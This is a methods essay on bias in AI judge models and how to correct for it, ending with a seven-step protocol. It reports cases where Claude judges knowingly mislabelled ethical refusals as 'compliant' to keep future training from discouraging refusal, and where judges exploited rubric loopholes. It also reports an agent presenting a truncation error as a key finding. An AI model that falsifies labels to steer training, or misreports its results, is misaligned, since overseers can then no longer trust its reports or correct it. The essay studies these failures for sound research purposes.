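Even with an agreed definition, a judge can make errors at different rates on different models. For example, two models might each be sycophantic in 10% of their answers, and a judge might catch 90% of these cases for both. But it might wrongly flag 5% of Model A's other answers and 15% of Model B's, perhaps because Model B has a more effusive style.

| Per 1,000 answers | Model A | Model B |
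|---|---|---|
| Truly sycophantic | 100 | 100 |
| Sycophantic and flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Not sycophantic but flagged | 45 | 135 |
| Total flagged | 135 | 225 |
| Measured rate | 13.5% | 22.5% |

The study would report that Model B is 9 percentage points more sycophantic than Model A, although the two are equally sycophantic. The judge labels 94.5% of Model A's answers correctly and 85.5% of Model B's, or 90% overall. If a paper reported only the overall accuracy, readers would have no reason to doubt the reported difference in sycophancy.

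Researchers can detect the error by having people label a separate random sample of answers from each model without seeing the judge's labels. With 200 answers per model, they should find about 20 sycophantic answers from each. On the same answers, the judge will flag about 27 from Model A and 45 from Model B. It therefore overstates Model A's rate by 3.5 percentage points and Model B's by 12.5, and subtracting these errors brings both rates back to 10%.

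Subtracting the same correction from both models' rates would not remove the false 9-point gap between them. The judge overstates the rate by 8 points on average, and subtracting 8 from each would give 5.5% for Model A and 14.5% for Model B.

The human samples also show whether the judge is worth using. If it has labelled many thousands of answers, the corrected rate for Model A has a margin of error of about 3.2 points, compared with 4.2 for the 200 human labels alone. For Model B, the corrected margin is 5.0 points, so the human labels are better on their own. With both rates corrected, the margin on the gap between the models is about 6 points, which is narrow enough to cast serious doubt on a gap of 9 points but too wide to detect a real gap of 3 or 4.

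False flags matter more when the behaviour is rare. If each model were sycophantic in only 1% of its answers, the same judge would flag 5.9% of Model A's answers and 15.8% of Model B's, most of them wrongly. In Petri's first trial, average sycophancy scores were below 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at about 0.007 and Claude Opus 3 at about 0.037. These scores are not shares of flagged answers, but scoring one model's ordinary transcripts slightly more harshly could create a gap of that size.

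### Models that judge their own output

A judge model may make different errors when grading different models' answers because it wrote some of those answers itself. Researchers call a judge's tendency to favour its own output self-preference.

Self-preference is hard to measure because a capable model's answer is often the best one available, so a judge that chooses its own answer may be right. To separate quality from self-preference, researchers can take questions that the judge answered wrongly and measure how often it votes for its own wrong answer. They then replace that answer with an equally wrong one from another model and repeat the vote. If the judge votes for both equally often, the likely cause is difficulty with the question, but if it votes for its own more often, the difference is evidence of self-preference.

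Removing the author's name may not stop a model from favoring its own text when it acts as a judge, because it can still respond to familiar wording. Feng (2025) reports in *Self Preference Undermines LM Evaluation* that altering a text to disguise its author can reduce this self-preference and make judges more accurate, but that some alterations don't help.

Self-preference is less likely to matter when the label describes a topic. Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, gave 16 open models short openings such as "Let's break this down" and collected 256,000 continuations. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B then labelled the topic of each text without a fixed list of categories. Some of the texts came from its own model family. Just over half of that family's texts were about programming or mathematics, while Llama's most common topic was literature, at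 9.1%.

Kwon and Zou report that their main findings held when they tried other labelling models, so the findings are unlikely to be explained by an error peculiar to GPT-OSS, such as GPT-OSS-120B recognising programming more readily in texts that resembled its own. They used Claude Opus 4.5, which had written none of the texts, to rate how advanced they were, a judgement closer to one of quality. It rated 68.2% of the GPT-OSS family's programming texts as advanced or expert, compared with 27.6% of Llama's.

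### When the judge knows what the label is for

A judge model's labels can also change depending on what the prompt says they will be used for. For *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) collected 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused on ethical grounds to help with either a surveillance system or experiments designed to distress AI models. Judge models had to label whether Sonnet had followed its operator's instructions. Because Sonnet had refused, the correct label was "non-compliant".

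Five Claude judges gave the wrong label in 62% to 86% of calls when told in the prompt that developers would use non-compliant transcripts to discourage similar behaviour in future models. When they were told instead that developers would discourage the behaviour in compliant transcripts, the error rate fell from 74.4% to 3.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 85.6% to 16.7% for Claude Mythos Preview. The transcripts and the right label were the same each time, so the stated consequence caused most of these errors.

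In some of their written reasoning, the judges acknowledged that Sonnet had refused but chose "compliant" because the accurate label would train future models not to refuse. In other cases, they redefined the category, treating the refusal as compliance with Anthropic's guidelines. The label was supposed to record whether Sonnet followed the instruction, although many people would approve of its refusals. A researcher using these labels to count refusals would have missed most of them.

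Mythos Preview still gave the wrong label in 27.8% of calls when no consequence was stated. In the cases Lynch and colleagues inspected, its reasoning usually exploited loopholes in the rubric. They therefore wrote a stricter rubric, under which refusing or delaying counts as non-compliant even when the reasons are ethical. When the original training consequence was stated, the stricter rubric cut Mythos Preview's rate of wrong labels from 85.6% to 6.7%.

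That improvement is smaller than it looks, because Mythos Preview no longer gave a usable label in about 68 of 90 calls (75.6%), mostly because it declined to give one. It gave the right label in 16 calls and the wrong one in six. Refusing to label is much better than giving a wrong label, but a researcher who discarded the refusals would find that 27% of the remaining labels were wrong. Opus 4.8 gave the right label in 92.2% of calls under the stricter rubric.

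The researchers also added "decline to label" as an option under the original rubric. The Claude judges mostly chose it, but when the prompt said that non-compliant transcripts would be negative examples, they still gave the wrong label in 4.4% to 26.7% of calls.

Judges from other developers made far fewer errors with the original rubric and training consequence, with error rates from 1.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 14.4% for Kimi K2.6. This doesn't show that they are more reliable in general, because the researchers chose refusals that Claude models tend to consider morally important, and other models might mislabel transcripts on other subjects. Most evaluations also don't tell the judge that its labels will train future models, so the highest error rates are a poor guide to how often judges err in ordinary studies.

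The same problem appeared when Lynch and colleagues asked Petri's auditor model to label the behaviour it had just investigated. When the prompt included the training consequence, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the wrong label in all ten runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in seven and GPT-5.4 in none. In one run, Opus accurately described a refusal in its report and then labelled it "compliant". Anyone who read the report instead of only counting labels would have noticed the contradiction.

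### A protocol for judge models

These results, together with those from social science, suggest seven steps. The order matters because each step relies on the ones before it.

| Step | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|
| 1. Write the definition before the hypothesis | Alignment data for the value of a strict definition; social science for the order |
| 2. Hide the model's identity, the condition and the use of the label | Alignment data for the use of the label; other model evaluations for identity; social science for the condition |
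| 3. Test the judge with renamed and swapped labels | Social science |
| 4. Use judges from different developers | Alignment data |
| 5. Have people who disagree label a random sample | Social science |
| 6. Report all configurations | Alignment data and social science |
| 7. Correct the estimate | Social science |

Researchers should write the definition of a label before they form a hypothesis. For sycophancy, the codebook should specify whether praise, hedging and tone count, and how to code an answer that is flattering but accurate. Researchers who have already predicted which model is worse may resolve these cases in favour of their prediction. Reading some answers first is a sensible way to find gaps in the definition, but researchers shouldn't then test the hypothesis on those answers. OpenAI developed its five forms of bias from its own models' answers, so the list may miss forms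 that are more common in other companies' models.

**2. The judge should not know the model's identity, the condition or how the label will be used.** Hiding the condition is difficult for sycophancy, because a judge can't tell whether an answer panders to the user without knowing what the user believes. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking a model the same question with and without the user's opinion. The judge then labels each answer separately for accuracy and tone, without seeing the user's message, and the researchers calculate how much the opinion changed the labels. Some answers will still reveal the condition, for instance by opening with "You're right that...".

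**3. Researchers should test the judge with renamed and swapped labels.** In the study of refusals, the label "compliant" may have implied approval. Researchers could replace it with "carried out the instruction" or a neutral code and see whether the errors fall. They should do this on a small set of clear cases before the judge labels the full collection.

**4. Judges should come from different developers.** A majority vote among the five Claude judges would have mislabeled many of the refusals, and their agreement would have made the result look reliable. Adding GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro would have revealed the problem. A mixed panel can still share errors, so human labels are needed even when its judges agree.

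**5. People who disagree with one another should label a random sample.** They should work separately and without seeing the judge's labels, which would influence their own. Anthropic aims for Claude to describe each side's views in a way that side would recognise and support, and people from that side are the obvious ones to ask whether it does. The students in Jain and colleagues' study ranged from very liberal to very conservative, but each rated how well explanations reflected their own views, so we can't tell from the ratings whether a liberal and a conservative would label the same answer alike.

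The labellers could include one person who counts excessive praise as sycophancy and another who counts only false agreement. Researchers should report each person's results separately. If both find Model B more sycophantic than Model A, the conclusion holds under either definition. If they rank the models differently, averaging their labels would hide the main finding, which is that the ranking depends on how sycophancy is defined.

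**6. Researchers should report all configurations**, including the judge's version, the prompt, the settings and the treatment of missing labels. Lynch and colleagues found that a limit on the length of Opus 4.8's output had cut off some answers before they reached a label. Raising the limit increased its measured error rate from 50.0% to 74.4%. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), which tested models on everyday tasks from the research group Epoch AI, describes a similar mistake by GPT-6 Astra. It ran an experiment with too low a limit, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and it reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

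**7. Correcting the estimate.** The correction should be calculated separately for each model, using human labels of that model's answers, and the margin of error should account for the judge's mistakes. Lynch and colleagues measured how often models misbehaved in other scenarios by running each scenario 20 times per model and having GPT-5.5 classify the transcripts. Their error bars show how much the rates might change with another 20 runs but, as they point out, leave out GPT-5.5's errors. With only 20 transcripts per model in each scenario, people could label them all, which would make the correction unnecessary. The correction is more useful when a judge has labelled thousands of answers and people can read only a few hundred.
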